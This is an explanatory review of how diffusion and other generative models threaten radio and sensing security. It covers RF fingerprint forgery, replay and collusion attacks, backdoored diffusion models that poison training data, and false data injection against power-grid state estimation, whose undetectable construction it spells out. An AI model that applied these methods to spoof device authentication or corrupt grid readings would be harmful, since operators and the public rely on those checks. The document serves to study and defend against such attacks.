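# Diffusion models as a security risk in communication and sensing: generated signals, poisoned training data and the limits of watermarks

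## What is a diffusion model, and how does one become a security problem for radio and sensing?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes new data out of random noise. During training, it receives examples with noise added and learns to estimate that noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce an image, a stretch of speech or a radio signal that resembles the examples. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) improved the method until its images were about as good as those from good image generators of the time. Radio engineers have since adopted it, largely because they are short of data, as recording real signals in buildings is slow and expensive.

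The same ability causes three security problems. First, an attacker can use a diffusion model to produce a signal or sensor reading that a receiver accepts as genuine, or to reconstruct information the attacker was not meant to see. Second, someone can corrupt the model's training data, which may give the model a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Third, even when no attacker is involved, nobody can trace the data a model generates, because a generated recording may contain nothing to show that no antenna received it. Researchers therefore try to mark such data with watermarks, hidden patterns that a detector with the right key can find.

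One incident can combine all of these risks. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes a corrupted diffusion model that supplies training images to other people. The model adds a trigger to the images of one class. The images still look right, but a classifier trained on them inherits the backdoor. Son, Chien and Kim (2025), in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G*, expect something similar in future mobile networks. A compromised diffusion model could feed bad samples to a shared learning system, whose bad updates would then degrade the diffusion model. The paper argues that this loop could occur but does not test it, since its only experiment concerns a language model that chooses antenna positions.

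Much of the wireless literature is about how diffusion models can help defenders. *Generative Diffusion Models for Mobile Edge IoT Security*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, surveys their use in intrusion detection and explicitly excludes attacks on the models themselves. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), another survey, covers such attacks and describes the countermeasures as still in early development.

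### Adding noise and taking it away

Let x_0 be a clean piece of data, which may be one number or many thousands, and let e be noise of the same size, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The forward process mixes the two:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

The number a_t sets the mixture of data and noise at step t. It starts near 1, where x_t is almost all data, and falls towards 0, where x_t is almost all noise. In the thousand-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weight on the original falls to about 0.006 by the last step. The formula also lets the trainer compute x_t for any step without working through the earlier ones.

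Training uses that shortcut over and over. The trainer picks an example, a random step t and some fresh noise, forms x_t, and asks the network for an estimate ê of the noise. The penalty is the squared difference between truth and estimate, averaged over examples, steps and noise:

loss = average of ‖e − ê(x_t, t)‖²

Nobody has to label anything, because the trainer made the noise and knows the answer. Ho and colleagues derived this loss by simplifying a longer one that weights the steps unequally. On a standard set of small images the simple version did much better, with a Fréchet inception distance of 3.17 against 13.51. (That measure compares the statistics of generated and real data, and lower is better.)

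An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean data, by rearranging the first formula:

estimate of x_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √a_t

For example, if x_0 = 2, a_t = 0.25 and e = −0.4, the noisy value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.654. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the formula gives exactly 2. If it estimates −0.5 instead, the formula gives about 2.17, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of about 0.17 in the data. The multiplier is √(1 − a_t)/√a_t, which grows quickly as noise makes up more of the value. At a_t = 0.01 it is almost 10, and the same error in the noise would produce an error of about 1 in the data.

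That is why an ordinary sampler does not leap from pure noise to a finished result. It estimates the clean data, moves only part of the way there, and asks the network again. The sampler of Ho and colleagues also adds a little fresh noise at each step, so one starting point can lead to many different outputs. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, leave the fresh noise out. Their sampler moves from step t to an earlier, cleaner step s by reusing the network's own estimates:

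x_s = √a_s · (estimate of x_0) + √(1 − a_s) · ê

Suppose the sampler has made the bad guess and moves to a_s = 0.64. It arrives at 0.8 × 2.17 − 0.6 × 0.5, about 1.44, where the right value would be 1.36. The error has shrunk from 0.17 to 0.08, and the network makes its next estimate from a cleaner input. The procedure is no longer random, so each starting noise leads to exactly one output. It can also skip steps. Song and colleagues used the same trained network to produce images in 20 to 100 steps that were comparable to those of thousand-step models.

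Most users want a particular kind of output, so they also give the network a condition, such as a caption, a label or the name of a room. *Generative Diffusion Models for Wireless Networks* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this usually works. Cross-attention lets the network use the relevant parts of the condition while it removes noise. Classifier-free guidance sets how closely the output follows the condition, though following it more closely reduces variety. In radio, the condition may be a user's location or a pilot signal, a known pattern that a transmitter sends so that the receiver can measure distortion. Conditioning matters a good deal to an attacker, who usually wants a signal that seems to come from a particular device or room.

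Two variants come up often. A latent diffusion model compresses the data with a separate network, adds and removes noise only in the compressed form to save computation, and then expands the result. Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, trains the network to predict the direction of travel along a straight line between a noise sample and a data sample.

### Running the sampler backwards

If a given starting noise always leads to the same output, it should be possible to recover the noise from the output. This is called inversion, and one family of watermarks depends on it because the mark is embedded in the starting noise.

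Stepping back from x_(t−1) to x_t is circular because it requires the network's noise estimate at x_t, and x_t is not yet known. The standard method uses the estimate at x_(t−1) instead and assumes the two estimates are close. Taking more, smaller steps makes this assumption safer. When Song and colleagues encoded small test images into noise and decoded them again, the mean squared error (with pixel values between 0 and 1) was 0.014 for 10 steps, 0.0023 for 50 and 0.0001 for 1,000.

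But a method can rebuild an image without finding the noise that produced it. Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026), in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, generated pictures of faces, bedrooms and churches from known noise, then tested how well existing methods recovered that noise. Standard inversion had a mean squared error of 0.80 on faces and 0.60 on bedrooms, while guessing zero everywhere would score about 1. Two methods that refine each backward step by repetition rebuilt the faces almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.00002, but their error on the noise was higher than standard inversion's, at 0.88, so quite different noise can evidently produce nearly the same picture.

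Zeng and colleagues traced much of the error to the first backward steps, where the standard shortcut is least accurate. Replacing the first step with a direct numerical search cut the error on faces to 0.24 but increased the time per run from 1.5 to 76 seconds. Inversion is still an estimate, but a watermark detector can tolerate some error because it checks for statistical agreement over thousands of values. However, the tests used clean images from simple models without captions, and did not include the distortions a signal picks up when it crosses a room.

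### The signals at stake

A digital radio records a waveform as a list of number pairs called I/Q samples. Each pair gives the signal's strength and phase at one instant, and engineers usually write it as a complex number, I + jQ. Everything the receiver does later, from decoding a message to identifying its sender, starts from this list.

No two transmitters are manufactured exactly alike. Small flaws in their amplifiers and oscillators leave a pattern in the I/Q samples, called a radio fingerprint. A receiver can use this fingerprint to recognise a device without a password, but a forger can also try to imitate it.

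Channel state information (CSI) describes how walls, furniture and people changed a signal on its way to the receiver, not the device that sent it. Receivers measure CSI to undo the distortion. Waving an arm also changes the signal's path, so the same measurement can detect motion. *Generative AI Meets Wireless Sensing* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use Wi-Fi, radar and radio tags to recognise gestures, detect falls, identify people's gait and locate devices. Radar transmits a signal and measures its echoes. The delay gives an object's distance, and the shift in frequency gives its speed.

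Plans for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, include joint sensing and communication, in which one transmission both carries data and probes the surroundings. A false signal can therefore disrupt both functions. Son and colleagues give the example of an attacker who records legitimate signals and resends them later, making the network's picture of its surroundings inaccurate.

In semantic communication, the sender transmits learned features of a message instead of the message itself, and a neural network at the receiver rebuilds the content from them. When that network is a diffusion model, it can fill in what the channel destroyed, but only with plausible guesses.

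Diffusion models already have legitimate uses in all these areas. In *Diffusion Models for Future Networks and Communications*, Luong, Hai and colleagues (2025) list channel modelling, signal detection, data reconstruction and semantic communication among the models' uses, and find them especially suited to very noisy conditions. In sensing, Yang and colleagues distinguish generators that only supply extra training data to an existing system from those that do the task themselves.

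### RF-Diffusion, a generator for radio

*RF-Diffusion* (Chi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) can do both. Its design is based on the observation that image generators handle radio badly. A radio recording is a time series with much of its information in its frequencies, and its values are complex numbers, so a model that ignores phase loses half the signal. The forward process therefore adds noise in time and blurs the spectrum at each step. The blur is mathematically equivalent to fading the signal unevenly along its length, so the formula has the same form as the one above, but with a weight that varies from one moment to the next. The network learns to undo both the noise and the blur, and it works with complex numbers throughout.

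Chi and colleagues collected more than 20,000 Wi-Fi CSI sequences and 13,000 radar sequences, each labeled with the room, the device placement, the person, and that person's position, orientation and activity. RF-Diffusion generates sequences conditioned on these labels. They compared generated sequences with real ones by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. RF-Diffusion scored 0.81 for Wi-Fi and 0.75 for radar. The Wi-Fi score fell to 0.71 when the model used noise alone instead of noise and blur.

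Adding the generated data to the training set of two gesture recognisers improved their accuracy by 4.7% and 11.5% when they were tested in a different room or set-up. As more synthetic data was added, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, because the synthetic data began to make the training set less realistic. In another test, the model used measurements from a real multi-antenna system to estimate one part of a radio channel from a neighbouring part of the same band. Its estimates had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 27 decibels, which means the error carried about one five-hundredth of the power of the true signal.

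Such a generator matters for security because it can produce signals for a chosen room, person and activity, and because its code and trained model are public. Chi and colleagues did not transmit any of the signals they generated or test them on a receiver that checks for fakes. A high similarity score shows that two files are alike, but not whether a forged signal would still fool such a receiver after passing through the attacker's transmitter and the air.

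Whole waveforms are also harder to generate than channel measurements, because the model has to get the message, the path and the receiver's noise right together over a long stretch of signal. Li, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *ALF*, call this task comparatively understudied. Their generator uses flow matching on compressed signals and produces up to 32,768 I/Q samples per antenna, about a millisecond of a typical mobile signal. A classifier trained only on its output recognised waveform types in the test set with 84.5% accuracy. This test is called "train on synthetic, test on real", but the "real" recordings also came from a simulator.

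### How diffusion compares with older generators

Many published attacks on radio and sensing systems used older kinds of generator, so the differences between those and diffusion models matter when interpreting the evidence. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to tell them from real data. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, learns to compress data into a code and expand it again, and it generates new data by expanding new codes. The table follows the comparison by Fan and colleagues.

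| | GAN | VAE | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | High, but may miss part of the variety in the data | Often blurred | High, with good coverage of the variety |
| Training | Unstable, medium cost | Stable, low cost | Very stable, high cost |
| Generation | One pass, fast | One pass, fast | Many passes, slow |

Diffusion's lead in fidelity is less clear for radio than the table suggests. In the Wi-Fi test by Chi and colleagues, a plain diffusion model scored 0.65 for structural similarity, slightly below the GAN at 0.68 and well above the VAE at 0.47, but it beat both on Fréchet inception distance. Only the version redesigned for radio won on both measures, so the type of model is a limited guide to how good a forgery will be.

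GANs typically fail through mode collapse, in which the model produces a few kinds of output very well and rarely or never produces the others. This is a serious flaw when the output is used as training data, but it may matter little to an attacker, who needs only one convincing fake and can discard the rest.

Older generators are faster than diffusion models. In 2020, Song and colleagues reported that the original diffusion method took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 tiny images, while a GAN took less than a minute on the same graphics card. The gap has since narrowed. According to Fan and colleagues, the original method takes around 1,000 steps, deterministic sampling takes 10 to 50, and consistency models, which learn to jump from noise to result, take only one or two. Li and colleagues report an average hundredfold speed-up over earlier signal generators.

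The slowness of diffusion models protects against some attacks more than others. A wireless channel can change within milliseconds, so a forger who must respond to those changes in real time cannot wait for a thousand passes through a large network. Someone preparing false training data, or a recording to play back next week, has no such time limit. An attack that succeeds with a GAN therefore won't necessarily succeed with a diffusion model, whose output might look more real but arrive too late.

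### What an attacker may know

Reports of attacks also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the target, and a high success rate means little unless the reader knows what was assumed.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can calculate how any small change to the input would change the output. This is the most favourable case for the attacker, and it is sometimes realistic because much of this information is already available when a product is built on a public model.

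In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the model and observe the result, which may be a label or just whether a door opens. Each try takes time and may raise an alarm, so any report of the attack's results should include the number of tries.

An attacker with no access to the target has to work from general knowledge, intercepted signals, or a substitute model. Attackers who use a substitute hope that whatever fools it will also fool the target, which researchers call transfer. Researchers don't all use the term "black-box" in the same way. Son and colleagues class the replay of recorded signals as typically black-box, although an attacker can record and resend a signal without ever querying the model.

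An attacker's knowledge of a system is also different from its access to that system. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image generation in which the attacker sees neither the model's weights nor its training data, and in one version not even the user's prompts. This attacker knows very little, but must be able to run code inside the victim's own software to interfere with the supply of random numbers, which few outsiders can do. In radio, the requirements are often physical or organisational, such as a transmitter within range, a recording of the right device, or a way to get files into somebody's training set.

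## Can a generated radio signal pass for a trusted transmitter?

A receiver that relies on radio fingerprints has to learn them first. Each authorised device transmits for a while, and the receiver trains a neural network on the I/Q samples. When a sender later claims to be one of those devices, the network checks the new signal. Some networks pick the most likely device from the enrolled list. Others reduce the signal to a short list of numbers and accept it if these are close enough to a stored example. The operator has to decide how close is close enough, allowing for the way a genuine device's signals vary with noise, temperature and position while still rejecting other transmitters.

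The method needs no secret key and no extra work from the device, so it appeals to makers of cheap sensors and to operators of old satellites that nobody can upgrade.

### Why a perfect copy fails

Karunaratne, Krijestorac and Cabric (2020), in *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication with a Generative Adversarial Attack*, write the received signal as

y = f_R(f_C(f_T(x)))

where x is the ideal signal, and f_T, f_C and f_R stand for what the transmitter, the channel and the receiver do to it. The receiver distorts every sender's signal in the same way and the channel keeps changing, so a well-trained network should go by f_T. An attacker has different hardware, f_A, and usually transmits from a different place, so its signal x′ arrives as f_R(f_C′(f_A(x′))). To pass, x′ has to contain the victim's flaws and also cancel the attacker's.

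A radio's carrier frequency is always slightly off because no oscillator is perfect. If the victim transmits 3,000 Hz too high and the attacker's radio adds 870 Hz, a perfect copy of the victim's waveform leaves the attacker's antenna 3,870 Hz too high. To match the victim, the attacker has to generate an offset of 2,130 Hz. This correction is easy because frequency offsets add up. The attacker can't simply subtract an amplifier's distortion, because it depends on the strength of the signal and interacts with other flaws.

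*On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes forgery as a chain of such errors. The attacker first estimates the victim's flaws from a recording that already contains the flaws of the attacker's own receiver. The attacker then generates a waveform and sends it through an imperfect transmitter and an unknown channel. The victim's receiver filters and corrects the signal in ways the attacker may not know. Each stage can enlarge the errors from the one before.

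### Early attacks: a nearby receiver, or a yes and a no

Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing*, trained a GAN end to end to imitate a trusted transmitter's signals. The attacker's transmitter acted as the generator, and a receiver controlled by the attacker acted as the discriminator, reporting which signals it recognised as fake. The attacker placed this receiver right next to the victim's so that a signal that fooled one would probably fool the other. In simulation, the victim accepted 7.9% of random signals, 36.2% of replayed signals and 76.2% of GAN-generated signals.

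Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020) gave the attacker more antennas in a follow-up, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air*, and the success rate rose to 88.6% with two and 100% with four. They also ran the networks on embedded hardware, where generating a signal took less than a millisecond, but they only simulated the attack itself. The simulated device fingerprints were very simple, differing only by fixed phase shifts, and the victim's classifier based each decision on a stretch of signal that carried eight bits.

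The attack by Karunaratne and colleagues doesn't need the extra receiver. Their impersonator learns only whether the victim accepted or refused each signal. It distorts its transmissions slightly at random and gradually favours the distortions that get through, within a limit that keeps the message readable. This is a form of reinforcement learning and requires no knowledge of the classifier. In simulations with ten authorised devices, nearly every signal got through once its power was at least a hundred times that of the noise. On a testbed of eight real radios, six of them authorised, the team reported success rates above 90% under suitable conditions.

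The drawback is that the impersonator needs many tries, with about 25,600 answers from the victim receiver in one simulated case. Karunaratne and colleagues point out that an attacker could spread these over a day, at one every 3.4 seconds. But the surroundings would have to stay fairly constant throughout, and the receiver would have to keep answering. A receiver that locks out a sender after a few refusals would end the attack early.

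### How strong is plain replay?

*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reports that replay attacks succeeded 95.96% of the time in a laboratory, without a generative model. The attacker recorded four authorised radios from its own position, then replayed the recordings to a receiver. All the devices were indoors and out of each other's direct line of sight. Replay had looked weak in the 2019 simulation, and engineers widely assumed that it would be, for the reasons above.

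Besides hardware flaws, the network had learned features of the room around the receiver and the pattern of the message. In a second test, every authorised device sent the same frame, and the attacker sent that frame too, from its own radio and without imitating anybody's hardware. The network attributed 98.06% of the attacker's signals to one authorised device. When the content was random, its most frequent answer accounted for only 48.03%.

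These figures look worse than they are, because the network had to label every signal, even one from an unauthorised transmitter, as coming from one of four authorised transmitters. But the obvious fix, rejecting any label with less than 95% confidence, stopped only about a fifth of the attacker's signals in one version of the test and a twentieth in the other.

A high success rate can therefore come from a poor classifier as easily as from a good forgery, so a generative attack should at least beat replay on the same system before anyone attributes its success to the generator. Replay can't send a new message, but a generator could in principle put the victim's fingerprint on any content, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

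### Attacks with a helper

Collusion attacks also use a second receiver, the helper, but it can be in a different place from the victim. In *Colluding RF Fingerprint Impersonation Attack Based on Generative Adversarial Network*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed one that used a GAN. According to *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), it succeeded more than 90% of the time but could not handle a channel with many echoes, because the helper and the victim then receive quite different signals.

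The 2025 attack gets around this by exploiting a defence. Many receivers now use fingerprints that are supposed to ignore the channel. At each frequency, the power that arrives is the product of what the device sent and what the channel did to it. A logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log(received power) = log(device's share) + log(channel's share)

The receiver then subtracts the average over all frequencies, which removes the channel's effect as long as the channel affects every frequency equally. The resulting fingerprint is much the same anywhere in the building, so the receiver can rely on it, but a helper in another corner can also measure it. When Xu and colleagues tried the attack on raw I/Q samples instead, the classifier's outputs were almost random.

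The generator is a VAE trained to keep the waveform natural, match the victim's spectrum, and make the classifier identify the signal as the victim's. The last objective requires a copy of the classifier, so this is a white-box attack. Although VAEs tend to blur images, the VAE worked better here than a GAN. The GAN failed because its discriminator learned to detect the fakes so quickly that the generator got no useful feedback, and the receiver kept attributing the generated signals to the wrong device.

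The test was a MATLAB simulation with ten authorised devices and one attacker. The devices differed only in I/Q imbalance, a mismatch between the two numbers in each sample. The success rate exceeded 95% in most conditions. But without a direct path between sender and receiver, it ranged from 97.4% in one model of an office to 0.2% in another, and it was 12.4% in a model of a moving vehicle. Xu and colleagues attribute the low rates to severe fading. Echoes may also have contributed, because they affect some frequencies more than others, so the subtraction no longer removes the channel cleanly.

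### Generated signals through real radios

In a simulation, the attacker's hardware has only the flaws programmed into it. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) used real radios, though it sent nothing over the air. Its target was a published system that identifies Iridium communication satellites by condensing the opening of a message into a fingerprint and comparing it with a stored one. The attacker replays the opening of a satellite's message after a GAN has altered it to cancel the marks that the attacker's transmitter will leave. During training, every signal went through a transmitter, a cable, a device that imitates satellite channels, and a receiver.

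The table gives equal error rates. An operator can move the acceptance limit to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more attacks, and vice versa. The equal error rate is the value at which the false alarm rate and the missed attack rate are the same. A system with an equal error rate of 50% does no better than guessing.

| Channel | Plain replay | Replay with the GAN's correction |
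|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Rural, direct line of sight | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Dense city, no line of sight | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The GAN helped a good deal in the rural channel but not at all in the city. In the cable test it could add little, because replay alone had already brought the fingerprinting system close to random guessing. Smailes and colleagues got almost the same results with radios the GAN had not been trained on, so an attacker could apparently train it once and use it on several radios of the same type.

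The most capable attack so far doesn't use a generative model of waveforms. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) train a neural network to describe a Bluetooth device with eight numbers, including its frequency offset and the imbalance between its I and Q parts. An ordinary formula for Bluetooth signals then rebuilds the recording from those numbers and the decoded message. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and recorded signals, so the attacker doesn't need to know the device's true flaws beforehand. To forge a signal, the attacker puts the victim's eight numbers and a new message into the same formula. A second version makes further small corrections using a substitute classifier, which the attacker trains on its own recordings.

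The attacker in this study has no access to the victim's receiver or classifier, only to signals it has recorded itself. The first tests fed the forged samples straight into the victim's classifier. With 12 enrolled devices, it took more than 97% of the forgeries for the intended device, where chance would give 8%. With 31 devices the figure was between about 40% and 50%, against 3% by chance. Larger groups contain more devices with nearly the same flaws, so the forger hits a neighbour more often. (An attacker who would be content with any authorised identity would do better.)

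Albousayri and Hamdaoui then transmitted the forgeries by cable, across 1.5 metres of open air, across the same distance with a metal obstacle, and across 7 metres in a room with many echoes. The success rate fell as the signal became noisier. But when they measured and corrected for the errors of the attacker's own transmitter, the success rate rose by up to 20% and came close to the rate without transmission.

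They also rebuilt the VAE attack of Xu and colleagues and tested it on the same devices. The attack worked very well when the attacker had the victim's classifier and failed badly otherwise. So the 95% from the simulation depends heavily on access that few attackers would have.

Two features of the Bluetooth study favour the attacker. The victim's classifier had to assign every signal to one of the enrolled devices, and all 31 devices were the same model of circuit board. *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification* notes, in a discussion of earlier work, that radios of the same make and model have the most similar fingerprints, which makes them easier to mimic. In the Bluetooth study, classifiers based on the change in phase from one sample to the next resisted the forgeries best and were also the most accurate with genuine devices.

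### Where are the diffusion models?

None of these attacks uses a diffusion model, and there seems to be no published experiment in which a diffusion model forges a device's radio fingerprint and a receiver accepts the transmitted signal. *Generative AI for Secure Physical Layer Communications* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists uses of GANs and autoencoders in authentication but leaves the entry for diffusion models blank. Newer attacks still mostly use the older generators. *Intrusion Into RF Fingerprint Authorized Wireless Communications With Generative-Adversarial-Network-Based Attackers* (Deng, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a GAN. According to Albousayri and Hamdaoui, this attack also models the amplifier's distortion but assumes full access to the classifier.

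Despite its title, the 2025 conference paper *Generative Forgery Attack for Radio Frequency Fingerprints Spoofing*, by Lu, Xu and Hua, seems to describe altering signals rather than generating realistic ones. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's summary, a neural network predicts a small disturbance that makes the classifier err, and the attacker must know the exact stretch of signal that the classifier examines. Members of the same group followed it with *Black-Box RF Fingerprint Spoofing via Surrogate-Guided Generative Perturbations* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its title suggests that this attack also uses disturbances. Such attacks can work without a generator of realistic signals. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a single disturbance that works on many signals and reached 81.7% success against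 LoRa, a long-range radio system for sensors, with almost no prior knowledge of the target.

Some receivers check the channel instead of the hardware, assuming that a device in a known place produces familiar channel state information (CSI). *Adversarially Robust MIMO Physical Layer Authentication for Non-Stationary Channels* (2025) also models an attacker with a GAN, which learns the distribution of a legitimate user's CSI and retrains as conditions change. The paper treats the GAN's output as the CSI that the receiver measures. A real attacker would have to shape a transmission so that it produces those values at the receiver after crossing a path the attacker doesn't control.

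Defenders have already used diffusion models to help identify transmitters by their radio fingerprints. *Noise-Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Using Denoise Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a model that removes noise from weak Wi-Fi signals so that the effects of small hardware flaws become visible again. The model was tested on six commercial Wi-Fi adapters. An attacker with a poor recording of the victim's signal could presumably use the same technique to clean it up, though nobody appears to have tested this.

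A diffusion model might capture flaws that a formula with eight numbers leaves out, such as amplifier distortion. Its slowness would matter little, because a device's flaws change slowly. But these attacks seem to be limited by problems that a more realistic waveform wouldn't solve: the attacker lacks the victim's classifier, echoes and noise disturb the signal, or many devices have similar flaws. An explicit formula also lets the attacker put in any message without retraining a model.

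### How hard is forgery in principle?

Zhang and colleagues propose judging a forgery by "stable hitting", which requires the forged signal to land repeatedly inside the region that the receiver accepts, across packets, times and channel conditions. This is a stricter test than a success rate per signal. If a system demands ten accepted packets in a row and each one succeeds independently, a forger with 97% success per packet would get through about 74% of the time, and one with 50% success about once in a thousand attempts. In practice the packets are not independent. A forgery that fails because of a fixed error will tend to keep failing, and one that the receiver accepts will tend to keep being accepted. None of the experiments above reports success over a whole session, so it is hard to say how often a forger would get through.

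According to the framework, much of the difficulty of forgery comes from errors that build up along the chain. The experiments support this only for errors that fluctuate. Albousayri and Hamdaoui measured their transmitter's constant errors once and corrected for them. Changing echoes and noise are harder to correct for, and the GAN's correction brought no improvement in the city channel that Smailes and colleagues used.

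Zhang and colleagues stress that the attacker only has to produce a signal that this particular receiver accepts, not rebuild the victim's transmitter. The laboratory study of replay shows how wide the range of accepted signals can be, since the receiver accepted an unmodified radio with the right frame almost every time. How hard a fingerprint is to forge therefore depends on the classifier as well as the hardware. The framework is conceptual and has no theorem or measurement that quantifies this difficulty.

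Zhang and colleagues recommend random pilots, timing checks and challenge-response, in which the receiver sends an unpredictable request that the device must answer. These would stop an attacker who can only replay old recordings. They would be less effective against one who can add the victim transmitter's flaws to any message, unless the correct answer also depends on a secret.

### Catching rogue transmitters

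A receiver can also look for signs that a signal comes from no enrolled device. Dhakal, Shekhar and Niure Kandel (2025), in *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting*, recorded ten radios of the same model and treated seven as authorised, two as rogue and one as a stranger for setting the threshold. Their network names the most likely authorised device, but it rejects the signal if its confidence is too low. They report an F1 score of 0.987 for rogue detection. (This score combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of rogue signals caught, and 1 is perfect.)

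That result comes from the validation data, which the team had also used to choose the threshold. It contained one unfamiliar radio and no generated signals. For the later test, they added 1,000 samples from a GAN trained on the authorised devices. These samples never passed through a transmitter, so they lacked the flaws that a real attacker's radio would have added. The team also hadn't trained the GAN to defeat this detector. A similar confidence rule did poorly in the replay study, where the attacker's signals came from another radio in another position, so the 0.987 may not carry over to a different room.

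Smailes and colleagues found that the discriminator of the GAN they had built for their attack was a more promising detector. It separated genuine satellite messages from replayed ones with an equal error rate of 0.4%, and the result held when they exchanged the attacker's radios for others. The discriminator needs genuine signals from only one transmitter, so the operator of a single satellite could use it. However, it seems to work by recognising traces of the attacker's software radio. Expensive laboratory signal generators leave fewer traces and have reproduced complete fingerprints in earlier experiments, but Smailes and colleagues did not test them because of their cost.

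### Why a secret key still works

Cryptographic authentication relies on secret keys instead of hardware flaws. In a common design, the device and the receiver share a key. The device calculates a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and accepts the message only if the tags match.

A model trained on any number of recordings could reproduce the victim's frequency offset, amplifier distortion and pulse shapes, but it still couldn't calculate the authentication tag for a new message. That requires the secret key, which is not in the waveform and can't be worked out from the tags if the algorithm is sound. A random guess at a 128-bit tag is right about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts, however realistic the signal is. Some systems place a keyed tag in the waveform itself, and the security of that tag also depends on the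 key.

Replay needs a separate precaution, because a recorded message already has a valid tag. Designers usually include a counter, or a random number the receiver has just chosen, when calculating the tag. An attacker who steals the key can defeat both protections, and one who relays a live exchange between two distant parties may also be able to. Jamming also remains possible.

Forged fingerprints are therefore most dangerous where the fingerprint is the only check. Many older satellites transmit without cryptographic protection, and their operators can add fingerprinting on the ground without modifying the spacecraft. Smailes and colleagues advise these operators to combine fingerprinting with other countermeasures.

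## Can generated readings deceive a sensing system?

A false sensor reading can do damage even when nobody doubts who sent it, because people and machines act on the value. Sensor networks often guard against this by comparing readings with each other. The power grid is the best-studied example.

### How a grid checks its meters

A control centre cannot measure everything directly. It collects readings from meters around the grid and works out the state of the network from them. In the simplest model, the state is a list of voltage angles, one for each junction (or "bus") except a reference bus. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks*, write the relation as

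z = Hx + noise

Here z is the list of readings and x is the unknown state. The matrix H gives the reading each meter should show in each state, and depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Because there are more meters than unknowns, the readings have to agree with one another. The control centre finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and checks the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that x̂ does not explain. A large residual triggers an alarm.

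Suppose two power lines join into a third, with a meter on each. The system estimates the flows on the first two lines, and the third meter should show their sum. The true readings are 40, 60 and 100 megawatts. An attacker changes the first reading to 70. No pair of flows fits 70, 60 and 100, and the closest fit is 60, 50 and 110, which differs from each reading by 10. If the meters are normally accurate to within a megawatt, these differences trigger an alarm, but they do not show which meter is wrong.

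Now the attacker raises the first and third readings together, to 70, 60 and 130. These fit perfectly, and the control centre concludes that the first line carries 70 megawatts instead of 40. Real meters have some noise, but that doesn't help, because any small mismatch stays exactly as it was. In general, an attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, produces

z + Hc = H(x + c) + noise

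The estimated state moves by c and the residual doesn't change. Engineers call this false data injection. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows H and can alter readings on their way to the control centre, but has not taken over the centre itself. Working out H from intercepted readings usually takes hours or days.

An operator can defend the grid by protecting enough meters to determine its whole state. In the example, protecting only the third meter still lets the attacker report 70, 30 and 100, but protecting the first as well prevents this, because the first and third together determine the second. Zhang and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly broken through such protection, including cryptographic safeguards. Relying on a few trusted meters also removes some of the original system's redundancy.

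### GenAI-FDIA

An attacker may not need a generative model if simple algebra can defeat the test. Razzaque and Hira (2026), in *GenAI-FDIA*, want one mainly for defence, to generate examples for training attack detectors. Such examples are scarce because real attacks are rare and grid data is commercially sensitive.

They compared 20 generators: GANs, VAEs, diffusion models, normalising flows (which turn noise into data through reversible steps) and hybrids of these. Ten were basic versions, and the other ten added a projection, which adjusts each generated attack to satisfy physical constraints such as the balance of power. The tests used three simulated grids, two with 14 buses and one with 30. Two of the grids used the linear model above (engineers call it the DC model, even though the grid carries alternating current), and the third used a fuller set of alternating-current measurements.

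The attacks were run against the residual test and a neural network trained to reproduce normal sequences of readings. The network raises an alarm when it reproduces a sequence badly. The table shows how often each detector missed the diffusion models' attacks.

| Simulated grid | Plain diffusion, residual test | Plain diffusion, neural detector | With projection, residual test | With projection, neural detector |
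|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, DC | 86.6% | 7.4% | 94.0% | 0% |
| 30 buses, DC | 91.2% | 0% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 14 buses, AC | 100% | 90.8% | 100% | 52.1% |

On the first grid, the diffusion model with projection came closest to the statistics of the reference attacks. Matching those statistics evidently does not ensure that an attack satisfies the grid's equations, because the residual test caught the two diffusion models most often, while 17 of the other 18 generators evaded it every time.

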